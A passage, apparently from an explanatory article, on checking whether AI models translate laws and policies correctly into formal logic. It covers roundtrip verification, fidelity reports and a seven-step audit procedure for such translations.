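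One story concerned a police system that infers people's race from their faces. Four translations of the AI Act prohibited it and four did not, because the models translated the law enforcement exception differently. Legal commentators also disagree about that clause. For the retention rule, the solver would identify the firms whose verdict depends on the undefined starting day.

This method can't find errors that both translations share. When translating another provision, on unfair contract terms, two models made the same mistake about when a term counts as individually negotiated. The models also received only the text of each article, without the definitions and guidance a lawyer would consult.

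*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a check that starts with only one translation. A model turns a rule into logic, turns the logic back into English, and translates that English into logic again. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. In tests on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, 45% to 67% matched before any repairs, depending on the model and the subject. The rules that repeatedly failed often had exceptions, nested conditions or limits that depended on another fact. A match is only moderate evidence of a good translation. If the first formula drops the court-order exception, the English version will probably lack it too, and the second formula will match the first.

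AWS automatically produces a fidelity report, which scores a translation and links each rule to statements in the source document. The links can save a reviewer time, but the scores come from AWS's own system, so they don't replace an independent check.

An auditor can combine these methods in the following order:

1. Obtain the law or policy in force, not just the specification the developers worked from.
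2. Match every clause to a condition in the formula and every condition to a clause. A clause without a condition may be a gap, and a condition without a clause may be an invention.
3. Have another person or model translate the policy independently, and give the cases on which the translations differ to a lawyer.
4. Ask the lawyer to write down the correct verdicts for cases on each side of every limit and exception, such as 90 and 91 days, before anyone runs them.
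5. Check which branches of the program those cases used, and add cases for the rest.
6. Have people answer the model's questions on a sample of real documents, and compare the answers one by one. Include documents with complicated facts, since the verdict can be right by luck when two answers are wrong.
7. Repeat the affected tests whenever the policy, the formula, a question or the model changes.
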